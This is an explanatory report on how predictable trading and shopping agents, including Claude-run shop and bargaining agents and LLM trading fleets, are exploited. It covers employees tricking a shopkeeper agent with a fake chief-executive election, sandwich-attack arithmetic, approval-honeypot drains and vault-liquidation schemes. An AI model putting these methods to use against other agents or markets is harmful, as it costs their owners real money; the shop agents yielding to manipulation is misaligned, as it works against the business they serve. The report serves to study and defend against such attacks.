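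Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shopkeeper agent needed the chief executive's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The business still started to make money, which Anthropic attributes mainly to the new tools and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic adds that employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

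The employees switched to other tricks. One persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods from their own installation. These trials had no control group, so they can't measure how much the bias shrank, but they show human opponents changing tactics when one stops working. The shopping experiments did not include this kind of adaptation. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

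### Bargaining between unequal agents

A seller that makes concessions predictably is easy to exploit. If it asks $75 and always proposes the midpoint between its price and the buyer's, a buyer who opens at $55 pays $65, and one who opens at $35 pays $55. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, received an offer of $55 and suggested splitting the difference. One sale does not establish a habit, but a buyer who saw the same response several times could start opening lower.

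In Anthropic's experiment, 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week without supervision. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

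People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, where 4 means fair to both sides, and people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices, so an owner may not be able to make up for a weaker model with firmer instructions. But the price gap may not come from exploitation, because Opus may bargain better against anyone, and nobody had trained it to look for Haiku's habits.

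Other studies found that opening offers influence how agents bargain. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the final price of a camera was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and lower still when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market also influenced agents on the opposite side, who had no need to match it. Agents on the same side then improved on the best offer by the smallest possible step. An opponent who knows these habits can open with an extreme price and expect the replies to start near it. One buyer in the camera negotiations also made a mistake that the seller could not have counted on, offering $480, dropping to $475 and $450, then going back up to $480 and agreeing.

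Training can remove some of these habits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller facing several buyers who all opened with similar low bids. Before training, the seller pursued only the buyer with the marginally higher bid and sold for $19, just 25 cents above its cost. After reinforcement learning, it asked $34.99 and held out until one buyer offered $32.50. Its share of the available gain rose from 1.5 per cent to 84.7 per cent. This is a single example. The same training could also produce an opponent that exploits untrained agents.

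### Human shoppers have biases too

Sellers profited from predictable shoppers long before AI agents existed. People look more at the centre of a display and at the middle shelves, according to research cited in *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), and platform badges also influence them. Allouah and colleagues found that their agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. If people have weaknesses similar to those of agents, a buyer might be no worse off letting an agent shop for them.

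One reply is that copies of one model share their biases, so a seller, like an adversary of trading agents, can find a bias with little testing and exploit it in many targets. There is strong evidence that little testing is needed. Buecheler and colleagues needed 1,152 short queries to measure the effect of one sentence on one model. They also tried nine sentences on GPT-4o, picked the most effective and tested it again on the same products. It supported a price premium 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine. Kireyev's full set of hotel choices takes one run per model.

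A bias is harder to exploit at scale because owners' instructions and model updates can change it. Asking Gemma2 9B to act for a particular kind of client raised the value it placed on a review point from $70 to $215. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so any seller who had paid for the bottom row would have lost the advantage. Competitors can also copy a successful trick. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study of search assistants in which recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers manipulated their pages.

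People share biases too, and shops can test them on real customers, but people differ more from one another than copies of a model do. Kireyev notes that price sensitivity varies severalfold between households. Where one model does much of the buying, its preferences largely determine demand, and they may be far from a typical person's. In studies of hotel booking, people valued an extra review point at up to about $61 a night, while the models in the hotel test valued it at $68 to $1,071. The methods differ and no people took the same test, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A hotel that raised its rating by a point could still charge many of these agents more than most people.

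## Measurements of trading ahead of predictable orders

A hotel could charge many AI agents extra for a better review score, but showing that any hotel does so requires market records rather than an experiment. The oldest relevant records are from stock exchanges.

### Large orders on stock exchanges

A pension fund that wants to buy $2 million of one company's stock usually splits the order into many small purchases to avoid pushing the price up at once. This makes its trading predictable, because after fifty small purchases another is likely. High-frequency traders, firms that trade with very fast programs and hold few shares at the end of most days, are well placed to notice the pattern.

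Hirschey (2021), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, found that high-frequency trading firms' purchases and sales precede those of other investors. This pattern was stronger when other investors found it harder to disguise their orders, and some firms' trades were consistently better predictors than other firms' trades.

Hirschey's result concerns other investors as a group, while *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) examines individual orders. Four large institutions provided records of 5,136 orders in leading Swedish shares from 2011 to early 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took 156 trades over a little more than four hours. At the end of each day the exchange published which member firm had made each trade, so the researchers could see how ten large high-frequency firms traded while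 the orders were being filled.

During the first hours of a fund's buy order, the firms as a group sold about $20,000 net to the fund. If the order was still running after about seven hours, they began buying, and by 20 hours they had bought about $300,000 net. Only about one in six buy orders lasted long enough for this switch. The pattern for sell orders was similar but statistically weaker in the early hours.

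The fund and the fast traders might be reacting to the same news, but Hirschey reports that faster reactions to news or past returns do not explain why the fast traders trade first. The Swedish study matched each order with a period when none of the four institutions was trading that share but volume, returns, volatility and the balance of orders were similar. In the periods matched to buy orders, the fast firms still sold into rising prices at first, but they did not later build a large position in the direction of the price change. The comparison for sell orders is less clear. This matching accounts for anything visible in prices and volumes, but it cannot rule out that a fund and a fast trader had each learned something that prices did not yet reflect.

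The cost to the funds is also hard to measure. When the firms' trading in an order's direction was one standard deviation higher, the fund's cost was $4,480 higher (the average was $4,294) and the firms' gross profit was $850 higher, so most of the extra cost did not go to these firms. Their trading may not have caused some of it, because they mainly joined orders that carried information about the share's value. The price of such a share was usually still at its new level a day later, so buying it would have become expensive anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld make no causal claim, but they find that the funds' share of trading fell by about half after the firms switched sides, which suggests that the funds noticed.

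In the theory of predatory trading, other traders know from the start who has to sell. Here they apparently needed most of a trading day to recognise a multi-million-dollar order. An agent that places a small order is much harder to spot, unless it keeps repeating the order.

### The arithmetic of a sandwich attack

On a public blockchain, an attacker often doesn't have to infer what a victim will trade, because a pending order's size and limit are visible. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 X and 1,000 Y, charges no fee and keeps the product of the two holdings at 1,000,000. If a victim sells 10 X to the pool, it then holds 1,010 X and must hold 1,000,000 / 1,010 = 990.10 Y, so the victim receives 9.90 Y. Now suppose an attacker sells 20 X to the pool before the victim does.

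| Trade | Pool afterwards | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sells 20 X | 1,020.00 X and 980.39 Y | 19.61 Y |
| Victim sells 10 X | 1,030.00 X and 970.87 Y | 9.52 Y |
| Attacker sells 19.61 Y | 1,009.61 X and 990.48 Y | 20.39 X |

The attacker ends 0.39 X ahead and holds no Y. The victim gets 0.38 Y less than it expected, a loss of nearly 4 per cent. A bigger first trade would have taken more from the victim. If the attacker first traded 1,000 X, the victim would get only 2.49 Y for its 10 X, and the attacker would gain 7.5 X.

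With a slippage tolerance of 1 per cent, the attacker's first trade can be at most about 5.1 X, and a trade of that size earns the attacker about 0.10 X. A pool fee of 0.3 per cent on each trade would reduce this profit to about 0.07 X.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, work through the same order, tolerance and fee in a pool a tenth as large. The attacker again gains about 0.1 X, but needs a first trade of only 0.53 X to reach the victim's limit. The tolerance therefore keeps the loss to 1 per cent of the order in either pool, but the attacker needs less money in the smaller one.

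On Ethereum, the attacker can also keep other trades from landing between its own and the victim's. It bundles its two transactions with the victim's and offers whoever assembles the next block a payment for placing the three in the right order. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trader who spent 0.83 ETH, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO in May 2025, just after an attacker had spent 1.59 ETH on it. The trader received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, and the attacker's round trip brought in about $128.

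### Frequency, losses and concentration on Ethereum

The tracking service EigenPhi recorded an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024, according to the same paper. EigenPhi's figures for a 30-day period that included mid-March 2026 imply about 2,000 a day. The most likely reason for the fall is that more traders were using private routes, which by then carried 85 per cent of trades on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges.

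The dollar figures need more care than the counts. EigenPhi reported total sandwich-bot profits of $4.75 million for those 30 days. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on the forum of the transaction-ordering company Flashbots, traces 99 per cent of that sum to three trades in nearly worthless tokens. In one, a bot paid 50 cents for a ten-billionth of a token. EigenPhi therefore calculated a price of $5 billion per token and valued the bot's small leftover holding at $2.36 million. In another, a user who had spent $1.44 appeared to have lost $1.79 million.

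Without the three errors, the average profit per attack falls from about $76 to under $1, and the average cost to the trader falls from about $98 to $22. Traders lost about $1.4 million in the month over the roughly 62,000 attacks that these averages imply. Competition among the bots left them with very little of this money, because they spent about $1.4 million in total on fees and on payments to the parties that assemble and propose blocks.

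A few operators still dominate sandwich attacks. The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* ties a single address to roughly 70 per cent of those on Ethereum, until the bot lost money to a trap in June 2026. Attacks also reach orders sent through private routes, and *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) identifies 2,932 such cases in the last two months of 2024.

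A person who trades once a year is as exposed to someone reading pending orders as a bot that trades every ten minutes, so none of these totals measures how often attackers exploit a trader's habits.

### Patterns that only look like attacks

Several cheaper networks process trades outside Ethereum and then settle them on it. They generally keep pending orders private, which should make sandwich attacks difficult. But their records contain many sequences in which one account buys, a second buys, and the first then sells, all in the same pool and block.

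*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, January 2026) examined about 54,500 such sequences on five networks from January to September 2025 and concluded that about 95 per cent were not genuine attacks. The table shows how often the supposed attacker's two trades were within 10 per cent of each other in size, as expected if it sold what it had just bought. It also shows the paper's estimate of the median result after fees.

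| Network | Sequences | Matching sizes | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50,952 | 14.3% | −$2.23 |
| Arbitrum | 2,576 | 24.6% | −$0.80 |
| Unichain | 795 | 7.3% | −$0.65 |
| Optimism | 177 | 5.1% | −$0.46 |
| ZKsync | 27 | 7.4% | −$0.44 |

Simple detection rules produce false alarms in two main ways. Many people trade through a router, a shared contract that passes their orders to a pool. If the rule identifies traders by the address that called the pool, two strangers who used the same router look like one attacker. And a bot that trades in both directions all day will sometimes, by accident, buy just before and sell just after somebody else's purchase. The median flagged bot on Base was involved in 14 such sequences in nine months, while the median bot made 6,315 transactions a day.

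The 95 per cent figure is less certain than the general finding. About 15 per cent of sequences pass the size test in the table, so the 95 per cent figure depends on further checks, one of which is doubtful. Gogol and colleagues expect a genuine attacker's first trade to be about half the size of the victim's. In the fee-free pool above, a larger first trade always earns the attacker more, up to the size the victim's limit allows. In the smaller pool, that size was only about a twentieth of the victim's trade.

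*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), a later study with different rules for identifying attacks, supports the main conclusion. It required the attacker to resell almost exactly what it had bought, and counted only bots that had made at least 100 sandwiches and used at least a quarter of their trades for sandwiching. It found 1,889 attacks on Base in the three years to June 2026 and none on Arbitrum. In the nine months that Gogol and colleagues studied, the only attacks it found on Base came in a short burst in February 2025, and each spread over several blocks. It therefore found no attack within a single block on Base in that period, although its rules would miss anyone who attacked only occasionally.

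### Attacks that relied on prediction

In these records, the burst of attacks on Base in February 2025 comes closest to exploiting a predictable trading bot. The victims were three scripted wallets. About every two minutes, one of them sold a similar amount of ether for a different token, and the loop ran more than 230 times. An attacking bot bought the same token one or two blocks before the wallet's trade and sold it one or two blocks after.

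The attacker put in 0.000688 ether and took out 0.000726 in the first of three consecutive rounds. It reinvested everything each time and finished with 0.000819 ether, a gain of 19 per cent in about four minutes. Its stake was only about 1 per cent of the victim's trade, and a trader has good reason to keep the stake small when the expected order may not arrive. Heimbach and colleagues report a success rate of 51 per cent for the bot, the lowest of the four attacking bots on Base. All its attacks together grossed $206.

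Outsiders cannot normally see pending orders on Base, and an attacker that could see them would have little reason to spread its trades over several blocks. Heimbach and colleagues therefore infer that the bot was predicting its victims' orders. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the bot knew which token came next. Either the sequence of tokens followed a pattern too, or the bot had another source of information.

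Two other bots made 1,448 attacks on Base in the spring of 2026, again on wallets with regular trading patterns. The bots closely matched their victims' transaction fees, even unusual ones, so they may have been able to see some of the orders. Their combined gross profit was $941.

Prediction is much more common where a program acts on a published rule. Lending services on blockchains get their prices from feeds that update when the market has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. An update can make a loan eligible for liquidation, so that anyone may repay the debt and take the borrower's collateral at a discount. A trader who knows the feed's rule and watches the market can submit the liquidation before the update appears, hoping the liquidation will execute immediately after it.

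In *Signals and Spoils*, Sevim and Torres (2026) studied where traders' transactions fell relative to price updates on Arbitrum, Base and Optimism on 10 October 2025, a day of record liquidations in crypto markets. They classed 64 liquidators (57 per cent of the total) as acting on predictions, and attributed 831 successful liquidations (39 per cent of the total) to this behaviour. Updates on Optimism also helped predict later updates on Arbitrum and Base.

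These traders predicted what a program would do, but the program lost nothing as a result. Their predictions mainly affected which liquidator got the discount, and most of the borrowers would presumably have lost their collateral to another liquidator anyway. The traders also sent many unsuccessful speculative transactions, which take up space and raise fees for everyone on the network.

### Two fleets of language-model agents

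The simulated crashes with 400 agents did not show how often real agents' orders coincide. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the first large record of this in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DX Research Group, the laboratory that built and ran both fleets they describe.

The first fleet traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. It consisted of 3,505 vaults, which were accounts that users had funded with real ether. One language model, Qwen3-235B, controlled every vault and could trade 12 speculative tokens on the Base blockchain. Users wrote instructions and set five sliders for preferences such as risk and trade size.

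On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. In another episode, vaults sold a token 438 times, a median of 9.5 seconds apart. An outsider who recognised either pattern early could have traded ahead of hundreds of orders. The agents' portfolios also grew more alike over the three weeks.

Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. The fleet made about 300,000 transactions, or about 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time is a low threshold. Nearly 93 per cent of trades fell in five-minute periods that contained both buying and selling, so the vaults were seldom all buying or all selling at once.

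The second fleet traded derivatives on Hyperliquid from June to August 2026, with around 100 agents active at a time. Most of these accounts held pretend money and traded at live prices. Almost all the agents ran on one model, Qwen3.7-plus, and their decisions showed several regularities:

- **Displayed coins.** The software showed each agent the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded coins. These nine made up 46.5 per cent of the agents' new positions, against 8.9 per cent if they had chosen at random.
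- **Fixed leverage.** The median position was five times the money behind it, whether the coin was calm or volatile.
- **Chasing.** Agents were about two and a half times as likely to buy after a sharp rise, or sell after a sharp fall, as the frequency of such moves would suggest. On average the price then went slightly against them.

The software around the model caused much of this. The coin ranked third among the gainers attracted 1.75 times as many new positions as the coin ranked fourth, although the two differed little except that agents saw only the third. Agents set their leverage according to the risk slider and any figure the owner had written into the instructions. An adversary would therefore learn more from the agents' screen and settings than from the model. For example, it could buy the fourth-ranked coin until it rose to third, then sell to the agents that can now see it.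 Fixed leverage also helps an adversary, because anyone who knows when an agent bought can estimate the price at which the exchange will force it to sell. At five times leverage, a 20 per cent fall in price wipes out the stake.

Individual choices were far less regular. In a separate test, the researchers gave models the same recorded situation three times and required them to trade. The two Qwen3.7 models changed the coin or the direction in 90 to 95 per cent of situations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35 per cent. An adversary who rented the fleet's model therefore could not have used it to predict a particular agent's next trade. The fleet as a whole was much easier to predict, since an adversary could expect nearly half of its new positions to be in nine known coins.

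### Did anyone trade against them?

Barton and colleagues did not test whether outsiders traded against either fleet, and the agents' losses are not evidence either way. The second fleet had lost about $217,000 by late July, adjusted for changing fees, but most of its orders never reached the exchange, so no opponent could have traded ahead of them. Its agents lost money mainly because they chose trades badly and took too much risk. About 3 per cent of positions ended in forced liquidation, and these accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses.

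The first fleet is a better place to look for trading ahead, because its orders were real and its trades were public. Only 16.2 per cent of its vaults finished in profit, but each trade carried a 2.3 per cent fee, which would drain an active trader's money even without an opponent. If outsiders also paid the fee, it would have discouraged them from trading ahead, because anyone who bought before the vaults and then sold to them would have needed a price rise of nearly 5 per cent to break even.

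One improvement that Barton and colleagues propose could make the agents easier to exploit. They calculate that each position would have earned 0.39 percentage points more if the agent had attached two automatic orders, one to sell after a loss of 2 per cent and one to sell after a gain of 4 per cent. The calculation uses recorded prices, which do not react to the agents' orders. In a live market, a fixed order to sell at 2 per cent below the purchase price would expose the agents to traders who push the price down to force a sale.

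In Alpha Arena, a trading contest on Hyperliquid with publicly identifiable wallets, six models each started with $10,000 of real money. The contest published profits and losses, but these don't show whether a model lost because it guessed wrong or because someone traded ahead of it. A researcher could test this more directly by searching Hyperliquid's public records for wallets that repeatedly bought just before a contest bot and sold just after it. The researcher could then check whether those wallets traded the same way in similar conditions when the bot was not trading, as in the Swedish study. People who copied the bots would complicate the result, because they buy after the bot and push the price in its favour. The accounts were also small, as were most of the announced orders on Hyperliquid that attracted little or no front-running.

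## Case reports: a sandwich bot and a liquidity vault drained

The bots in Alpha Arena had $10,000 each, hardly enough to justify an elaborate trap. The bot known as jaredfromsubway.eth held millions, and on 20 June 2026 an attacker took about $7.5 million from it in one transaction. In 2025, traders on Hyperliquid had twice targeted an even larger sum, held in a vault where the exchange's users pool their money. Each case was an actual or attempted liquidity drain, in which an agent or pool loses the funds it keeps available for trading. The attackers didn't need stolen keys because they knew what the victim would do in a certain situation and could create that situation.

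Most of what is known comes from security firms and reporters who reconstructed the events from public blockchain records. These records are good evidence of which assets moved and when, but much weaker evidence of anyone's intent.

### A fake market that paid real money

The bot then carried out most sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but the trap exploited its other activity, arbitrage between pools. It kept its working funds in WETH (a token worth one ether) and in USDC and USDT, which are each worth about a dollar. The attacker created counterfeits of all three. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* counts 131 of these tokens. They were presented as "wrappers", so anyone could hand over one WETH, receive one "fWETH", and trade that instead.

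CertiK's figures show why the first bait looked attractive. One fake pool held 0.1 fWETH and 0.1 of an invented token called fCAP, so the two traded at about one to one. A second pool held 0.086 fCAP and 0.116 WETH, which made one fCAP worth about 1.35 WETH. A trader who could swap WETH for fWETH at par could buy fCAP in the first pool and sell it in the second at a profit. The bot put in 0.0074 WETH and got back 0.0086, a gain of about $2 that the attacker funded.

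To make this trade, the bot had to approve the fake wrapper to spend its WETH. A genuine wrapper uses up this approval immediately by collecting the WETH. The fake wrapper did the same in the first trades, so no approval was left over.

The attacker then changed the wrapper to issue fWETH without collecting any WETH whenever one of the attacker's transactions landed ahead of the bot's in the same block. The wrapper still sent the bot a small real profit at the end of the circle, so the bot's balance rose as it should, but the permission remained unspent. Because the WETH had never left the wallet, the bot could commit the same WETH again in the next trade.

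According to Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, the approvals rose from about 0.007 WETH per contract to 0.6, 8.6, 10.1 and finally 92.16 WETH (roughly $160,000). The bot granted 423 approvals in 42 transactions. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) summarises a forensic report by the pseudonymous developer banteg, who found 16 open approvals of about 92.16 WETH each.

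In a single transaction at 18:49 UTC, the attacker called a hidden withdrawal function on 66 of the fake contracts. Each contract took what its permission allowed, for a total of 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT. The bot had already granted every permission the attacker used, so the withdrawals required no further action from it.

### Why the trades passed the bot's checks

The bot's source code is not public, so its checks have to be inferred from what it accepted. The fake tokens returned names such as "Wrapped Ether", and BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) notes that the fake pools emitted the same trade records as real ones. The price gap existed if fWETH was treated as real Wrapped Ether, and the bot received the profit. Granting approval to an unfamiliar contract was also routine, because a bot looking for arbitrage in new tokens has to deal with contracts it has not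 seen before.

CertiK and BlockSec agree that the bot assumed the wrapper would use up the approval, and that it did not check afterwards or cancel what remained. A test that only compares the balance before and after a trade would have passed every time.

Comparing balances was the standard advice. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a forum post about earlier traps of this kind, told operators to simulate each trade and check how their balances changed. Here that check would have shown a small gain. Even a simulation that looked at approvals could have missed the problem, because the switch was on only in blocks that contained the attacker's activating transaction. Without that transaction, the simulation would have shown the approval being used up normally.

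There is no sign that the bot learned anything, although CertiK writes that it came to trust the set-up and grew greedy. A fixed rule of accepting any circular trade that looks profitable would have accepted the last bait as readily as the first, even with no earlier wins. The small wins may have been a cheap way for the attacker to confirm that the bot took the bait and left approvals open. Or the bot may have favoured tokens it had profited from before, in which case the wins would have worked like the optimizer's training phase in the game-theory models.

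### Where the accounts differ

Blockaid sells a service, Cosigner, that checks transactions before an automated trader signs them, and it argues in its report that the service would have blocked the approvals. Blockaid says it had flagged the attacker's contracts as malicious before the final drain, but doesn't say when. Going by CertiK's block numbers, the attacker first used the switch about 54 minutes before the drain. Going by BlockSec's numbers, the first approval left open came about 35 minutes before it. So a flag raised five minutes before the drain would fit Blockaid's description but would have been nearly useless to the bot. CertiK and BlockSec also sell security services, though neither builds its account around a product that would have stopped this attack.

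CertiK, BlockSec and banteg all found that the wrappers consumed the early approvals in the ordinary way, although Blockaid also describes them as standing permissions that the attacker later used. The climb from 0.007 to 92 WETH therefore shows how much the bot would approve, and only the later approvals, granted in about a dozen transactions, were dangerous. The firms' counts of contracts can be reconciled, since the attacker deployed 131, activated 66, and held approvals from the bot on 60.

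The Block reports that the preparation took several weeks. Blockchain records show about 21 hours between the first bait and the drain. The receiving wallet had been funded on 7 June, so the planning may well have taken longer than the campaign.

Some reports, including BlockSec's, put the loss at $15 million, although BlockSec traced only $7.5 million. The higher figure came from an X account that used the bot's name and offered a bounty. The Block found that the account was probably run by an impersonator. The real operator seems to have sent the attacker a message on the blockchain. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* quotes the message, which began "Well played" and asked for 2,150 ether back, about half the amount taken, within 48 hours. CertiK traced 3,000 ether to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where funds come from.

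### A vault that has to take failing positions

Hyperliquid is an exchange for perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Traders can hold positions several times larger than their collateral. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. The exchange has to decide what to do when a trader's collateral is nearly gone.

According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, each position has a maintenance margin, the minimum the account must be worth, of 1.25 to 16.7 per cent of the position, depending on the asset. If the account falls below this minimum, the exchange tries to close the position in the open market. If that fails and the account falls below two-thirds of the minimum, a liquidator vault can take over the position and its collateral. For a $4.1 million position in the most tightly restricted kind of asset, the two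 thresholds are about $683,000 and $456,000.

The liquidator is part of HLP, the pool of users' money, and on average it profits from these takeovers because it keeps the remaining collateral. But the rule applies whether or not the vault could ever sell the position again. Hyperliquid also publishes the formula for the price at which an account fails, so a trader can estimate in advance when the vault will have to take over the position.

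### JELLY, March 2025

Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) identifies three accounts that used this rule on 26 March 2025. One took a $4.1 million short position in JELLY, a small joke cryptocurrency. The other two took long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million. Together the three had almost no exposure to the price, so the trades seem pointless without the vault.

Suppose the short account held $1.4 million in collateral and the price doubled. The two long accounts would gain $4.05 million. The short position would lose $4.1 million, but its owner could lose only the $1.4 million, so the vault would bear the other $2.7 million. The group would be $2.65 million ahead, nearly all of it at the vault's expense.

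JELLY's price rose, the short position failed, and the vault took it over. To close the position, the vault would have had to buy a huge quantity of a thinly traded token, which would have pushed the price up further. Other traders saw this and bought. FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025) reports that the vault was short 392 million tokens, so each one-cent rise in the price cost it about $3.9 million. Blockworks put the peak paper loss at more than $10 million, and FXStreet put the potential loss at $12 million.

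Hyperliquid's validators, who run its blockchain, then voted to delist JELLY and closed every position at $0.0095, the price at which the short had been opened, instead of the market price. This turned the vault's loss into a gain of about $700,000. Arkham calculates that the attackers had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn about $6.26 million, leaving some $900,000 in the two long accounts. They lost that amount unless they later recovered it, in which case they nearly broke even.

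The motive in this case seems plain, since the two long positions would have made a large profit. FXStreet reports that the unrealised profit was $8.2 million at one stage. The attackers apparently failed to predict how the people behind the rule would react.

OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025) concludes that none of the exchange's safety mechanisms worked. One of these was auto-deleveraging, an emergency procedure that covers a bankrupt position by forcibly closing profitable positions on the other side. According to The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*, collateral from other parts of the pool had previously moved in automatically. The liquidator's losses could therefore spread to the rest of the pool. Hyperliquid made several changes:

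- It capped the liquidator at a small share of the pool, and set a loss level at which auto-deleveraging begins.
- It tied the total size of positions in each asset to the asset's market value, so that traders could no longer build such large positions in such small tokens.
- It gave validators a public vote on delisting assets that fall below set thresholds.

It also promised to settle JELLY traders at a price favourable to them, except for the accounts it had flagged.

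The first change affects a central part of the scheme. In *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, Marziano found that auto-deleveraging ranks winning positions by leverage multiplied by profit and closes the highest first. In a repeat of the JELLY attack, the attacker's own long positions might well be near the top of that list. Marziano also found that JELLY was among the assets on Hyperliquid's test network whose bankrupt positions skip the usual loss threshold and go straight to auto-deleveraging, though the live exchange may use different settings.

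### POPCAT, November 2025

Eight months later the vault took a permanent loss. According to press reports, a trader spread about $3 million over 19 accounts and built large long positions in another joke token, POPCAT. The trader also placed very large buy orders just below the market price, which made the price look well supported, and then cancelled them. The price collapsed, the accounts failed, and the vault took over their positions, which it could sell only at a loss.

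This time nobody reset the price. The trader lost the whole $3 million, and the vault lost about another $4.9 million. A 30 per cent fall on positions worth $26 million, for example, would produce a combined loss of about that size. The trader's collateral would absorb the first $3 million and the vault the rest.

The trader, who lost $3 million to cost someone else $4.9 million, may have wanted to damage Hyperliquid. The trader may also have hedged elsewhere, for example with a short position in POPCAT on another exchange, which would have gained from the same collapse. Hyperliquid's records show every position on Hyperliquid, but not what the same person held on exchanges that keep customers' trades private. The visible loss therefore does not prove that the attack was unprofitable, though the hedge is only a guess.

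Hyperliquid briefly suspended withdrawals over its bridge to another blockchain, according to the same reports. Hyperliquid's documentation still contains the takeover rule. The reforms after JELLY can limit how much the vault loses in one such attack, but as long as it takes over failing positions, some of them will be ones that someone made fail on purpose.

### Cheap to learn, or cheap to use

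The attackers had to learn very different amounts about their targets. The vault's rule was in the manual. Marziano needed AI agents and much manual work to recover the finer details of Hyperliquid's closed-source program, but neither attack on the vault depended on those details. The vault's attackers needed money only to use the rule. The JELLY group had to deposit $7.17 million, and the POPCAT trader lost $3 million.

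By contrast, nobody had published how the bot handled approvals, so the attacker had to discover that it accepted a wrapper without checking it and left permissions open. Protos counts 6.4 million transactions by the operator's two bots, which gave the attacker plenty to study. News coverage had also shown that the bot would put up large sums for tiny gains. The Block reports that in May 2026 it committed more than $1.14 million to sandwich a swap worth a few dollars. The attacker could test whatever was missing from the records, at about $2 a time. If all 423 approvals had earned the bot that much, the bait would have cost less than $1,000, though the larger trades may have paid more.

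Neither victim adapted in time. The bot's owner had less than an hour, on a Saturday, and every trade in that time showed a profit, so an alarm triggered by losses would not have gone off until the money was gone. Hyperliquid had more warning, because Arkham notes that other accounts had used a similar method earlier that month. But the vault could not decline the JELLY position, and once it held the position it could not get out cheaply. In these cases, only the validators adapted quickly, and they could act only because the exchange's rules were less automatic than they seemed. They also wiped out the gains of ordinary traders who had bet on JELLY, so Hyperliquid had to compensate people afterwards.

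### If the victim had been a language model

Both victims ran on fixed rules, but the bot's weakness would carry over unchanged to many language-model agents, because the model typically chooses the trade and ordinary code carries it out. If that code leaves approvals open, the model's judgement won't protect the funds. The agent's balance would grow as the bot's did, and it might reasonably take that as a sign that the strategy was working.

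A less predictable agent would have slowed the attacker but not necessarily stopped the attack. The attacker needed 16 large approvals to drain the WETH. If the agent had accepted one offer in five, the attacker would have needed about 80 offers, which is still cheap at a few dollars each. The longer campaign would have given the owner more time to notice, which may be the main benefit.

Other parts of the trap would work poorly against a language model. The attacker relied on the bot to respond within seconds and to commit about the same sum each time. In the fleets that Barton and colleagues studied, models given the same situation again often chose a different coin or direction. A language model might also balk at a new, unknown token called fWETH. But it reads names and descriptions, so an attacker could try to persuade it, which was impossible with the scripted bot.

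A language model with discretion could have refused the JELLY position. But the exchange needs the vault to buy when nobody else will, so letting it refuse would remove much of its purpose along with the weakness.

### How common such losses are

These cases are known because they were large or, in JELLY's case, because the rescue was controversial. A bot owner who loses $20,000 has little reason to announce it, and a trap that no bot enters is rarely reported.

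In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) searched 65.8 million transactions sent to 6,554 Ethereum trading bots between January 2021 and May 2025. They confirmed 104 attacks that used a fake opportunity as bait, only three of which had been publicly reported. The attacks hit 36 bots and took about $2.76 million.

Those traps combined a predictable habit with a programming flaw. To save on fees, many bots authorize commands by checking who started the transaction. This check uses 8 units of computation (called gas), while a proper check of who is calling the bot can use about 450. An attacker creates a token containing hostile code and sets up what looks like a profitable trade. When the bot trades the token, the hostile code runs and sends the bot a command to transfer its funds. The command passes the check because the bot's own operator started the transaction,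 so the bot transfers the funds.

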